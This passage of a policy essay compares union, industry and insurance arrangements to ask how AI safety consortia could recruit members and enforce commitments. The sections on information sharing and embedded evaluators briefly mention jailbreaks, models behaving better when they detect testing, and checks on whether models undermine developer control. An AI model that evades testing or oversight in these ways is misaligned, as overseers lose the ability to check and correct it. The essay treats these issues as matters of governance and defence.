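|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Yes | 85% | 81% | 71% | 69% |
| Denmark | Yes | 77% | 74% | 70% | 67% |
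| Finland | Yes | 78% | 74% | 73% | 51% |
| Norway | No | 57% | 51% | 51% | 52% |
| Belgium | Partly | – | – | – | 47.5% |

Norway is the only country without a Ghent system where about half or more of workers belong to a union, according to the OECD's *Membership of unions and employers' organisations, and bargaining coverage*. Belgium's figure is uncertain. The Brussels Times' *Union membership down in Europe, with Belgium recording the sharpest fall* gives 39% for 2023, from a report that also puts Finland at 68%, so the figures seem to depend on how members are counted.

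The difference in union membership between Sweden and Norway is almost entirely in the private sector. In 2022, 79% of public employees belonged to a union in both countries, but only 38% of private employees did in Norway, compared with 64% in Sweden. In hotels and restaurants, where staff change jobs often and are hard to recruit into unions, 16% were members in Norway and 38% in Sweden, according to Kjellberg's *Changes in union density in the Nordic countries* (2025). This fits the idea that insurance attracts people who would not otherwise join, though the two countries also differ in other ways.

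Workers in all three Nordic Ghent countries can join a union's insurance fund without joining the union, so the insurance isn't strictly a member-only benefit. But many people think of the two as going together. In a Swedish survey, union members ranked access to the fund third among 18 reasons for joining the union, although they didn't have to join to get it.

An incentive that depends on a misunderstanding is likely to weaken as people learn the rules. About a quarter of the members of Sweden's union funds now don't belong to the union, and in the hotel and restaurant fund three-quarters don't.

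### Sweden raises the price

In January 2007, a new center-right government made Swedish workers pay far more of the cost of their unemployment insurance. Monthly fees at most union funds rose from about 90 to 105 kronor, or 54 to 63 after a tax reduction, to 330 to 365 with no tax reduction, according to Kjellberg's *The Decline in Swedish Union Density since 2007*. The government also ended a 25% tax reduction on union dues.

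Swedish unions lost 245,000 members in two years, or 8% of their membership. Union density fell from 77% in 2006 to 71% in 2008, after falling by only two points in the previous two years. Attitudes and the mix of jobs don't change that quickly, so the higher price is by far the most likely cause.

In July 2008 the government tied each fund's fee more closely to unemployment among its members, so fees diverged. The Municipal Workers' fund cut its fee from 337 kronor to 226 that month, and its union lost 3% of its members in 2008, half the previous year's loss. The hotel and restaurant fund raised its fee from 361 to 397. Its union had lost 19% of its members in 2007 and lost another 15% in 2008.

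The workers who faced the highest fees were also the most likely to lose their jobs. In earlier Swedish recessions, the risk of unemployment had led people to join unions. In 2009 it didn't, probably because the insurance became more expensive when workers needed it most.

By 2014 fees had fallen back to about their old level, but many of the members who had left had not rejoined. The share of blue-collar workers in unions kept falling, from 66% in 2013 to 58% in 2023, while the share of white-collar workers stayed at 73%.

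One reason for the difference is extra income insurance, which is reserved for members. The ordinary insurance covers wages only up to a ceiling, so many unions insure income above it. To claim this extra insurance, a worker has to belong to both the union and its fund. In the survey, it ranked second among reasons for joining, behind help in a dispute with an employer. But shop and hotel workers seldom earn enough to use it. Kjellberg and Nergaard found in *Union Density in Norway and Sweden* (2022) that white-collar unions had more success with these schemes, which offset some of their losses.

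Their analysis also shows the limits of this explanation. Blue-collar density fell in Norway too, where unions had no insurance funds to lose.

A member-only benefit can also become too expensive to provide. The Swedish Building Workers' Union had to abolish its extra insurance when unemployment among its members rose.

### Finland and Denmark gain competitors

Finnish unions lost members for a different reason. In 1992, after an initiative by employers, a fund called YTK with no link to any union began to sell unemployment insurance to workers in any occupation. YTK now has about 530,000 members, or one in five Finnish employees.

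Finland's union density fell by more than ten percentage points in less than ten years. Petri Böckerman and Roope Uusitalo, in *Union Membership and the Erosion of the Ghent System*, found that changes in the workforce and the labor market explained about a quarter of the decline, and concluded that the independent fund, YTK, was probably the main reason for the rest. Høgedahl and Kongshøj (2017), in *New trajectories of unionization in the Nordic Ghent countries*, attribute about 75% of the fall to YTK. That figure may be too high, because it leaves little room for other causes, such as a general loss of interest in unions among people born after the early 1960s.

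Between 2004 and 2014, the share of the Finnish labor force in any unemployment fund barely changed, going from 75% to 73%, while the share in union-run funds fell from 66% to 60%. Workers still wanted the insurance, but more of them bought it from funds that unions didn't run.

Most of YTK's early members could afford union dues. In 2000 they tended to be fairly young private-service workers in southern Finland with wages well above average, according to Eurofound's *Independent unemployment insurance fund undermining unions*. An organization connected to YTK later added individual services, including legal help, that were also a reason to join a union.

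Sweden also had an independent fund, from 1998, but it had only 5.7% of fund members by 2016. Høgedahl and Kongshøj suggest this was partly because it didn't offer the extra income insurance. Finnish unions had no such advantage, because Finland's ordinary insurance has no income ceiling and workers don't need a supplement.

In Denmark the competition came from other unions. A 2002 law let unemployment funds recruit from any occupation, which helped cheap "alternative" unions grow. These unions offer insurance and help with individual disputes but generally don't negotiate industry-wide contracts, which is one reason they can charge so little. By the end of 2023 they had one in five Danish union members. Without them, union density would have fallen from 72% in 2000 to 54% in 2023.

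An AI consortium could lose members in the same way. If companies joined mainly for a safety certificate, another group could offer a similar one for a lower fee and skip the research and testing that make everyone safer. Total membership across the two groups might still look high, as it does in Denmark.

### The Culinary Union

The Culinary Union represents cooks, housekeepers, servers and other hotel and casino workers in Nevada, which has had a right-to-work law since the early 1950s. The union has about 60,000 members, up from about 18,000 in the late 1980s. Union leaders and reporters usually say that more than 90% of covered workers join, compared with 83% in right-to-work states generally. By 2025 the union had contracts at every major casino on the Las Vegas Strip.

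The union's benefits are unusually good. Employers pay for a health plan with no monthly premium for workers. The union and employers jointly run a training academy that prepares housekeepers and kitchen staff for better-paid jobs. The union also helps people find work.

Workers mostly don't have to pay dues to get these benefits. Under federal law, a union can't negotiate a health plan for its members alone, so a covered worker who pays nothing gets the same coverage. A union that refers people to jobs can't favor its members either. But the health plan and the academy make a union job much better than a nonunion one, which gives workers a reason to want a contract, and employers that sign one get a trained workforce in return.

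Recruiting at work seems to explain more of why workers pay dues. The union has committees of workers in each hotel who ask new colleagues to join, and refusing a coworker in person is harder than ignoring a letter. The union has also shown that it will stand by people who take risks for it. About 550 workers went on strike at the Frontier hotel in 1991 and stayed out for more than six years, and reportedly none of them went back to work during the strike.

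Norwegian unions, which have no insurance to offer, rely on recruiting in much the same way. In a 2019 survey, 40% of union members said a union representative or colleague at work had recruited them, and 25% said they had joined on their own initiative.

A casino on the Las Vegas Strip also can't move to another state, and its nearest competitors have union contracts, so it gains little by resisting one. An AI company that joins the Frontier Model Forum, however, still has to compete with nonmembers everywhere.

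### A certificate for careful factories

Companies that can't be recruited by a colleague may still want a good reputation. Factories and other sites can earn one by meeting ISO 14001, a 1996 standard for managing environmental effects. A site must set goals, train its staff, keep records and correct problems, and an outside auditor must approve its system and check it again regularly. The standard requires a commitment to obey the law but sets no other limit on how much a site may pollute.

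*Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) treats certification as a member-only benefit that gives sites a reason to provide a public good. Everyone nearby breathes the cleaner air, but only certified sites can use the program's name to win goodwill from customers and regulators.

Potoski and Prakash tested whether this worked by studying more than 3,000 American facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act. A site that already obeyed the law might be more likely to seek a certificate, so they modeled the decision to join as well as its effect. They found that joining improved compliance with the law. In a companion paper the same year, *Covenants with Weak Swords*, they found that certified sites also reduced their emissions more than uncertified sites did.

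These results are much better than those for Responsible Care, whose members polluted no less than nonmembers. A likely reason is that ISO 14001 had outside audits from the start.

However, companies choose and pay their auditors, and the public can't see the audits. Olivier Boiral's 2007 study of nine certified Canadian organizations found that some of the activity was ceremonial, with employees doing paperwork for the audit that had little to do with their daily work. The compliance result may also reflect lenient inspections. If certification earns goodwill from regulators, inspectors might record fewer violations at certified sites even if those sites were no cleaner. The emissions finding eases this concern, but companies report those figures themselves.

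Some large buyers gave their suppliers a financial reason to get the certificate, beyond goodwill. In 1999 Ford and General Motors told their suppliers to adopt ISO 14001 within a few years. Losing Ford's business would have cost a parts maker far more than an audit.

### What the Frontier Model Forum keeps for members

The Frontier Model Forum announced its information-sharing agreement on March 28, 2025. It covers three types of information, which the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes:

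- **Flaws in models**, such as new jailbreaks or ways of corrupting the data a model learns from.
- **Threats**, including who may be trying to break into a model or tamper with it, and how.
- **Dangerous capabilities**, such as signs that a model could help build a biological weapon, carry out cyberattacks or act without human direction.

Only member companies can receive this information. Before the agreement, the Forum tested the idea by briefing researchers at other member companies on jailbreaks that Anthropic had found and on OpenAI's misuse reports.

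Members also agree to use the information only for safety and security purposes, such as testing their models, fixing weaknesses, detecting attacks and writing safety policies, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). This limit matters because a report that a rival's model has a dangerous new ability could also help a company build the same ability. The Forum hasn't said how it would find out if a member broke the rule.

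In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum reported in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* that, in the first year, members had shared collections of jailbreaks, better safety procedures and information about security weaknesses, and had used them to make their models safer. The Forum said the exchange had also helped it develop guidance and test data for prompts that could serve either legitimate research or an attack.

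The update included no figures, so it is impossible to tell how many warnings members exchanged, how many led to a repair, or whether one company supplied most of them. The last point matters because the agreement is voluntary and the Forum has described no minimum contribution. A member could read everyone else's warnings and send few of its own.

The agreement doesn't seem to have attracted new members either. It may still help keep existing members, since a company that left would presumably stop receiving warnings.

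### Why withholding warnings can backfire

Suppose a Forum member finds a jailbreak that makes several companies' models explain how to attack a power grid. If the Forum warns only its members, xAI has a reason to join. But until xAI joins or finds the problem itself, anyone who knows the jailbreak can use it on xAI's model, and an attack could cut power to people who had no say in whether xAI joined.

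Withholding warnings would hurt members too. Suppose that leaving one outsider unwarned adds a 2% chance each year of an accident in which each of six members would lose 100. The expected loss is 2 per member, or 12 in total. If the outsider joined instead, its safety work would be worth 3 to each member, or 18 in total. Members would do better by withholding warnings than by sharing them freely only if withholding gave the outsider more than a 40% chance of joining that year. The Forum's record since March 2025 gives little reason to expect that. The calculation also leaves out the harm to everyone outside the industry.

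The Forum seems to have recognized the problem. In the February update, it said it planned to pilot information sharing with nonmembers, starting with other frontier AI companies. In May 2026 it was still working on this, aiming to raise safety knowledge across the industry. It has not reported that any nonmember has taken part.

Sharing a members-only safety benefit with other companies would make everyone safer, but it would remove one of the few things a company gets only by joining. Companies may then choose not to join. In Sweden, workers can join a union-linked unemployment insurance fund without joining the union, and many do.

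A reasonable compromise is to ask outsiders for information in return. xAI could receive warnings if it agreed to report the flaws it found and to follow the same limits on use. It still wouldn't pay dues or delay its models, but it would no longer be a free rider on the warnings. Even this condition is probably a mistake for the most urgent warnings, because negotiating terms with an outsider gives more time to attackers who are already using a flaw.

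### Labels and government purchasing

A label is easier to withhold because it contains no safety information. A company that can't use it doesn't become more vulnerable to attack.

The Forum doesn't certify companies or models. The closest AI equivalent to ISO 14001 is ISO/IEC 42001, an AI management standard published in December 2023. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had been certified. Like the environmental standard, ISO/IEC 42001 covers how a company manages risk. It doesn't set a level of danger at which the company must hold back a model. A company can be certified without joining any consortium, so certification gives companies no reason to join the Forum.

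Labels have more force when governments use them to decide what to buy. EPEAT, an American rating for computers and other electronics, began as a voluntary register of products that met environmental criteria. In 2007 the president ordered federal agencies to choose registered products for at least 95% of their purchases in the categories EPEAT covered.

Apple tested that incentive in the summer of 2012, when it withdrew 39 products from the register. San Francisco officials responded that city departments would stop buying its computers. Within days Apple called the withdrawal a mistake and put the products back. Few voluntary schemes have regained such a large company so quickly. Apple had also heard complaints from ordinary customers, so government purchasing may not have been the only reason it returned.

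No government is known to favor Forum members when it buys AI. Such a preference might attract xAI, which could want the contracts, but it would do little to attract Chinese developers that have no prospect of selling to the American government. It would also be hard to enforce when only one or two companies offer the model an agency wants, because the agency may buy from a nonmember anyway.

A government that favored members would also overlook companies that behave carefully without joining a consortium, rewarding membership rather than safety. EPEAT avoided this problem by letting any manufacturer register products that met its criteria. An AI label could likewise be open to nonmembers, who would pay for their own checks. The consortium would find it somewhat harder to recruit, but customers would get a more accurate label and nonmembers would have a reason to become safer.

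### What a consortium can safely withhold

An agreement can safely reserve a benefit for members if withholding it doesn't make outsiders more dangerous. Government contracts meet this test, because a company that loses one loses revenue without its model becoming less safe.

| Benefit | Risk to the public if outsiders don't get it | Reasonable policy |
|---|---|---|
| Warning of a flaw that attackers could use | High | Share at once with every affected company |
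| Test material too sensitive to publish | Moderate to high | Share in confidence, in return for the results |
| General safety methods | Moderate | Publish |
| Training and legal advice for staff | Low to moderate | Charge outsiders more |
| Safety label | Low | Reserve for companies that pass the checks |
| Preference in government purchasing | Low | Reserve for companies that pass the checks |
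| Vote on the consortium's standards | Low | Reserve for members |

Some of these policies would be hard to apply. A consortium may not know which outsiders a flaw affects, and a warning sent to many companies is more likely to leak to attackers. The Forum says it wants to distribute some tools that are too sensitive to publish, so it will have to decide which outsiders it trusts. A warning may be less useful to a developer that releases its models openly, for example, because the developer can't recall old copies, and the warning could still leak.

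The vote on the consortium's standards may be the most useful benefit to reserve for members. It takes little to provide, and it becomes more valuable as customers and governments rely more on the standards. A company that expects to have to follow the standards would rather help write them. But members could abuse the vote by writing rules that suit their own products, which would give outsiders a good reason to reject the standards altogether.

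## Inspection, expulsion and shared insurance

Benefits reserved for members attract companies that want the benefits without the work. To deter them, a consortium needs a standard precise enough to show whether a company has met it, and an inspector with enough access to check compliance. The inspector's findings must reach someone with the power to act on them, and the penalty must outweigh what the company gained by cheating.

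In the six-firm example, a member gains 7 by secretly stopping its safety work. If each of the first three steps works 80% of the time, about half of cheats face a penalty, so the penalty has to be about 14 to deter them. If inspectors have so little access that their step works only 10% of the time, and the other two still work 80% of the time, the penalty has to be about 109. Few consortia could impose a penalty that large, so improving access is usually more realistic than increasing the punishment.

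Expulsion is the obvious penalty, though Responsible Care expelled nobody in its first decade. Expulsion alone is weak because a firm that cheats while the other five keep working gets 15 whether or not they expel it. It hurts only if the firm loses something reserved for members, and it hurts most if the firm can hardly operate without that benefit. American nuclear plants are close to that position.

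### The nuclear operators' institute

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The companies that ran America's other reactors saw that the public and the government would hold all of them responsible for the next accident, and that year they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. Joseph Rees called his 1994 history of the institute *Hostages of Each Other*.

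INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. The inspectors, some on loan from other plants, watch the staff at work and compare what they see with performance standards that the companies helped write. INPO then grades the plant from 1, the best, to 5. It shows the grade to the company but doesn't publish it.

The grade matters because other chief executives hear about it. Claims Journal (2010) reported that the chief executives meet several times a year, must attend the meeting on plant evaluations, and have to answer for their plants if they perform poorly. American Electric Power ran two reactors and dozens of other power plants. Michael Morris, then its chairman, said he always knew what was going on at the reactors and knew less about the coal-fired units.

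Insurance adds financial pressure to the embarrassment. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by its customers, covers damage to their plants. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* explains that a company has to belong to INPO to buy a NEIL policy, and that INPO's inspections affect the premium. The nuclear commentator Devanney thinks a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance at all.

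The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that can revoke a plant's license, stands behind both. Rees describes a case in which peer pressure was not enough, and INPO forced out the chief executive and chief operating officer of a plant's owner by passing damaging information to the NRC. Rees and the legal scholar Neil Gunningham argued that the industry keeps regulating itself partly because the government might otherwise regulate it more heavily.

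Because INPO's grades are secret, managers can admit problems without making them public, but the public can't check whether INPO is too lenient. Peer pressure can also keep problems hidden. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, embarrassing facts about both companies began to come out, and other plant owners pressed them to settle.

### Did INPO make reactors safer?

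American reactors have become much more reliable. They produced less than 60% of their maximum output around 1980 and more than 90% by 2020, and none has had an accident as serious as the one at Three Mile Island in 1979. Operators face fewer emergencies when a plant rarely breaks down, though reliability isn't the same as safety.

It is hard to say how much of this INPO achieved. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), from the industry's trade association, NEI, also credits the utilities' own safety culture, a strong independent regulator and a change in the regulator's approach to risk. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), INPO's Jeff Place gave most of the credit to the utilities' staff. Devanney credits INPO far more than the NRC, whose inspectors he considers paper pushers.

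Researchers could test Responsible Care by comparing members with outsiders, but they can't test INPO this way because every company that operates an American reactor belongs to it. NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* stated that INPO had 27 members and that they had belonged continuously.

The timing suggests that insurance alone was not enough. Three Mile Island already had liability insurance from American Nuclear Insurers, which employs nuclear engineers and inspects plants. Since 1975, federal law had also required every plant owner to contribute if a major accident at any plant exhausted that plant's insurance. The owners therefore had a financial stake in each other's safety for four years before they set up INPO. They acted only after an accident, and AI companies might also wait for one even if a law made them pay for each other's disasters.

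INPO also had an easier task than an AI consortium would. A company can't run a reactor without a federal license, so no careless outsider could undercut the members. Most utilities in 1979 were also local monopolies. One that shut a reactor for repairs had to buy replacement power, but it didn't lose its customers to the utility in the next state. It could also let that utility's engineers inspect its plants without giving away much of commercial value. OpenAI would give away far more if it let Google's engineers inspect its work.

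### The Bangladesh Accord

Clothing brands do compete for the same customers. In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed, killing more than 1,100 garment workers. The next month, brands and unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, a five-year agreement that courts could enforce. It eventually had about 200 signers, including H&M, Adidas and Primark, according to The Independent's *Trade unions reach $2.3m settlement on Bangladeshi textile factory safety*. The agreement covered more than 1,600 factories and 2.5 million workers.

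The Accord's engineers inspected each factory for fire, electrical and structural hazards, set deadlines for repairs and published the results. Brands had to make sure their suppliers could afford the repairs, and had to stop buying from any that refused to make them. This gave factory owners a reason to comply even though they had not signed the Accord.

Unions could take a brand to binding arbitration if it didn't meet its commitments, and in 2016 they brought two cases. They accused two brands of failing to make suppliers meet the deadlines and failing to help pay for repairs, according to The Fashion Law's *As Brands Adopt New Bangladesh Accord*. The arbitrators confirmed that the brands' commitments were binding, according to Freshfields' *Update on Bangladesh Accord and landmark arbitration rulings*. One brand settled in December 2017 and the other in January 2018.

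Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Unions reach second settlement under Bangladesh Accord with an apparel brand* reports that the second brand agreed to pay $2 million toward repairs at more than 150 factories and $300,000 to a union-run fund for workers. The repair money comes to at most about $13,000 per factory, which is little for a global brand. The settlement also kept the brand's name secret, so its customers never found out.

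The threat of arbitration may have done more than the payment to get factories repaired. IndustriALL, one of the two union federations that brought the cases, said that several of the second brand's suppliers sped up their repairs after the claim. One supplier had completed about 50% of its repairs in October 2016 and more than 90% a year later. Many of the brand's other suppliers were still near 50%, with only months left before the Accord expired.

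When the Accord's term ended in May 2018, it counted about 85% of the hazards from its first inspections as repaired across all its factories. Walmart, Gap and other North American retailers had declined to sign the Accord and set up the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety instead. The Alliance was weaker because unions could not take its members to arbitration, but it reported similar progress. When it closed in December 2018, it said its factories had finished 93% of their repairs.

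The two percentages aren't a fair comparison because the Alliance covered fewer factories, ran for several months longer and had dropped 178 factories that were making too little progress. It may also have worked harder because the Accord was operating alongside it. Still, the Alliance's record makes it unlikely that arbitration accounts for most of the repairs under the Accord. Both programs had engineers who could enter the factories and customers who could stop buying from them.

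Arbitration may have mattered more for what came next. Brands that still wanted an agreement signed a new Accord in 2018, and the Permanent Court of Arbitration confirms that the new Accord kept binding arbitration in The Hague. In 2020 a new local body, in which factory owners also had seats, took over the inspections, and in 2021 the brands and unions replaced the Accord again. The Alliance's members let their agreement end, and some of them joined a smaller successor that gave unions no role in enforcement.

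Each renewal also let brands leave without breaking a promise, and the unions had to recruit signers again. A fixed term makes a strict agreement easier to sign, but it also gives members a date when they can quit, as the Frontier Model Forum's three-year commitment does.

The unions are the part of the Accord that AI agreements most clearly lack. Brands had little reason to bring cases against each other, since each might be the next defendant. The unions represented the people who would die if a building collapsed, and they could file a claim without the brands' permission.

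### What evaluators can see at AI companies

Until recently, outside testers often saw only the finished AI model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. A model can do damage inside the company before anyone outside uses it, and much of the danger depends on how well the company monitors the model. A model may also behave better when it can tell that someone is testing it.

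Reviewers of written safety reports saw somewhat more. For one Anthropic report, the evaluator METR read a draft of an internal review and five passages left out of the public version, and got answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. But METR depended on what Anthropic chose to hand over.

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving METR "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools. METR will publish its conclusions, though Anthropic can require it to remove some sensitive material. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators.

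OpenAI followed on November 16 with narrower agreements with four organizations: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. METR chooses what to investigate within that run. Apollo Research will check whether models try to undermine their developers' control and whether OpenAI would notice. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models.

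Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will spend four months inside OpenAI. OpenAI can ask Apollo to cut confidential evidence from its reports, but it can't request cuts just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers so, which at least lets them see where the gaps are.

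Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the terms fall short of Sam Altman's September pledge to match Anthropic. The evaluators get four months with selected records, which is much less access than an employee has. For example, an OpenAI employee who became suspicious of a different training run could ask a colleague about it.

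Giving evaluators access also creates risks. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other they probed METR's systems. METR believes they got nothing sensitive. But an evaluator that holds secrets from several leading companies is an attractive target, which gives those companies a legitimate reason to limit what they share with it.

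### Who pays, and what happens after a bad finding

Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they examine or depend on it financially or operationally. METR, a nonprofit, raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it could probably keep operating if Anthropic stopped cooperating. Commercial evaluators are in a weaker position. Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's assignment looked much like contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. But Goodfire had reportedly turned down a chance to join OpenAI for more than $5 billion, which suggests it values its independence. It is unclear what OpenAI pays any of the four.

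Inspectors can have social as well as financial ties to the companies they inspect. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) notes that METR acknowledges strong social ties between some of its staff and employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR. The objection is fair, but few people understand frontier models well enough to inspect them, and most of those who do have worked with or befriended people at the companies.

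Gyges's stronger objection is that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. Dario Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks. But a bank can't remove supervisors because it dislikes their findings, whereas Anthropic could end METR's access.

The table compares the four steps in each case.

| Step | INPO | Bangladesh Accord | Evaluators at AI companies |
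|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Shared performance criteria | Building rules and repair deadlines | Mostly each company's own claims and commitments |
| Access | Whole plant | Whole factory | Broad at Anthropic, selected records at OpenAI |
| Who gets the finding | Other chief executives, the insurer, sometimes the NRC | Brands, unions and the public | The company and, after redactions, the public |
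| Penalty | Higher premiums, loss of insurance, possible loss of license | Lost orders for factories, arbitration for brands | None specified |

A published warning could still drive away an AI company's customers or prompt lawmakers to act. Under the White House Accord, auditors' findings also go to a committee of each company's board, which can stop a release but answers to shareholders. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the whole effort may achieve little if findings have little influence on companies' decisions.

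The first published reports will help show whether inspections change what companies do. If METR found that Anthropic had broken one of its own rules and Anthropic then delayed a model, that would be better evidence than signed agreements. Members of a consortium could also agree in advance to punish a company that failed an inspection, as far as antitrust law allows.

### Could an insurer do the enforcing?

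Insurance can make a company less careful. Suppose a safety measure costs a company 10 a year and reduces its expected bill for accidents from 30 to 15. An uninsured company would pay for the measure, but a company whose insurer covers every accident for a fixed premium would not, because the insurer would get all the savings. Economists call this moral hazard. If the insurer inspects the company and cuts the premium by 15 when it finds the measure in place, the company again has a reason to pay for it.

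*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* examines when the second effect is stronger. Its author, Cristian Trout, works for a company that insures AI, although it didn't fund the research. Trout expects insurers to help most with rare disasters, because customers already punish companies for everyday faults.

Trout doesn't think this will happen without a law. Optimistic founders tend to buy too little insurance, and insurers avoid new risks with no record of past losses. A broad law that required many companies to buy about $100 million of coverage would achieve little, because insurers would spread their attention thinly and exclude the worst disasters. Trout's preferred law would have these features:

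- It would apply only to the few developers at the frontier.
- It would name particular catastrophes, such as attacks on critical infrastructure, that the policy couldn't exclude.
- It would require coverage of about $2 billion or more.
- It would accept only financially strong insurers, and it wouldn't let a company insure itself through its own subsidiary.

Insurers told Trout they might cover a few hundred million dollars for a yearly premium of about 6% to 10% of the coverage limit. A $300 million policy would cost $18 million to $30 million a year, at least 36 times the Frontier Model Forum's probable fee. Trout expects few insurers to offer much more than $500 million. The developers would therefore have to form a mutual like NEIL. If they did not, the government could force insurers to share the risk.

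A mutual insurer is attractive for an AI consortium because its members would pay for each other's disasters, so each would want the others inspected. Members would also elect the board that set the safety conditions. The mutual would spread the cost of safety research across the companies that benefit from it.

If courts hold an AI company liable only when it was less careful than its competitors, an insurer that covers the whole industry can save money by keeping everyone's standards low. Trout therefore prefers strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. That would remove the advantage of low standards and make it harder for an insurer to save money through legal skill instead of preventing accidents.

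The hardest problem is setting the right premium. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who criticize the idea, note that insurers have struggled to tell which companies are well protected against hackers. Trout replies that even a crude premium based on how widely a company's models are used would discourage reckless growth, and that an insurer can refuse to cover a company that lacks certain safeguards. This is reasonable, but a consortium most needs to reward companies for being more careful than rivals of the same size, and a crude premium wouldn't do that.

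### Insurers are backing away

For now, insurers are moving in the other direction. In August, Jergler (2026) reported in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* that insurers were preparing to exclude AI risks. Rosanes (2026) wrote in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* that most policies still didn't mention AI in September, which could lead to disputes over claims. Lucas (2026) found in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* that exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies by November.

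Munich Re and several startups sell AI coverage for small and medium-sized failures, such as a faulty product. Coverage for disasters is limited because existing policies almost always exclude warlike acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, and they cap the payout for any one claim.

In its October IPO filing, Anthropic similarly warned investors that a single insurer, or even the whole insurance industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). A disaster could cost many times more than Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, and Sellers (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that the company's insurance had not fully paid for that settlement.

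So no insurer can yet do for AI what NEIL does for nuclear power. Losing coverage would also matter little to the largest companies, since Google's parent, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each have net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Smaller developers are easier to pressure, because business customers generally expect their suppliers to carry liability and cyber insurance. An insurer that covered only inspected companies might therefore influence startups long before it influenced Google.

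### Inspection and the companies outside

Inspection can make membership more attractive to a careful company, which might then join a program it had avoided because careless firms were members. In the earlier example of a safety program whose members charge customers more, each careful firm gained 7.5 if the careless firms stayed out and lost 1.5 if all three joined. Each careful firm would therefore pay up to 9 for inspections that kept the careless ones out.

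Inspection gives a careless company less reason to join, because it can no longer get the program's good name without doing the work. It therefore stays outside, uninspected. If customers don't pay more for members' products, inspection also discourages careful companies. Joining already costs a firm 7 more than it brings in, and if inspection adds 1 in staff time and disclosure, that loss rises to 8.

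The unions in Bangladesh could take a brand to arbitration only if it had signed the Accord. A brand that never signed could keep buying from unsafe factories, and the Accord's inspectors had no right to demand an explanation.

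## Making outsiders pay or comply

A law can bind companies that haven't joined a consortium. A *contribution* rule makes every company in an industry pay toward shared work, much as agency fees did for workers under a union contract. A *compliance* rule makes every company meet the same standard.

Outsiders cause two problems that need different rules. xAI pays nothing toward the Frontier Model Forum's work, and a contribution rule could change that. But xAI can also release a model while a Forum member is delaying one. Preventing that would take a compliance rule, because charging xAI $500,000 a year, the Forum's probable fee, wouldn't stop the release.

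A fee can change behavior only if it is large. In the six-firm example, outsiders would pay a charge of 2 and stay out, but a charge of 8 would lead them to join.

### Farmers who charge each other

For decades, American farmers have funded research and advertising such as "Got Milk?" through promotion programs called checkoffs. Agri Marketing explains that these programs were originally voluntary, and farmers could contribute by checking a box when they sold a product. Now producers typically vote, and if enough of them approve, everyone has to pay. National Taxpayers Union's *Nearly $1 Billion in Mandatory Fees on Agricultural Producers*, which criticizes the programs, puts the compulsory fees at nearly $990 million in one year.

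Cotton is the most useful case because its program tried both approaches. From 1967, every American cotton grower had to pay a small fee on each bale, but growers who didn't support the program could ask for their money back. Getting a refund took some effort because *7 USC 2110* required growers to apply personally, on an official form, with proof of payment.

GAO's *U.S. Cotton Market Before and After Import Assessments* (1996) reports that in the late 1980s about a third of the assessments cotton growers paid went back to them as refunds. The share of growers who claimed a refund may have been smaller, since those with large crops had more reason to fill in the form.

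In 1990 Congress passed a law that would end refunds of cotton growers' assessments and charge importers too, if a majority of those voting agreed. According to the National Cotton Council's *Determining a Methodology for Collecting Research and Promotion Assessments*, 45,595 growers and 625 importers voted in July 1991, and about 60% were in favor.

The program's income then doubled. Growers paid $27.6 million in 1990, after refunds, and $43.2 million in fiscal year 1994, when importers added another $13.6 million. If growers had reclaimed a third of their money in 1990, ending refunds would by itself have raised that year's income to about $41 million, so it probably explains most of the increase in growers' payments.

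Right-to-work laws made compulsory union payments voluntary, and the cotton growers did the reverse. Both cases suggest that voluntary payment weakens a group without destroying it. The cotton program had lasted 24 years with refunds before payment became compulsory. It had an advantage over unions in right-to-work states because it collected the money first and made objectors ask for it back. That would help an AI consortium less, because a refund form that might put off a busy farmer would not deter a company with a legal department.

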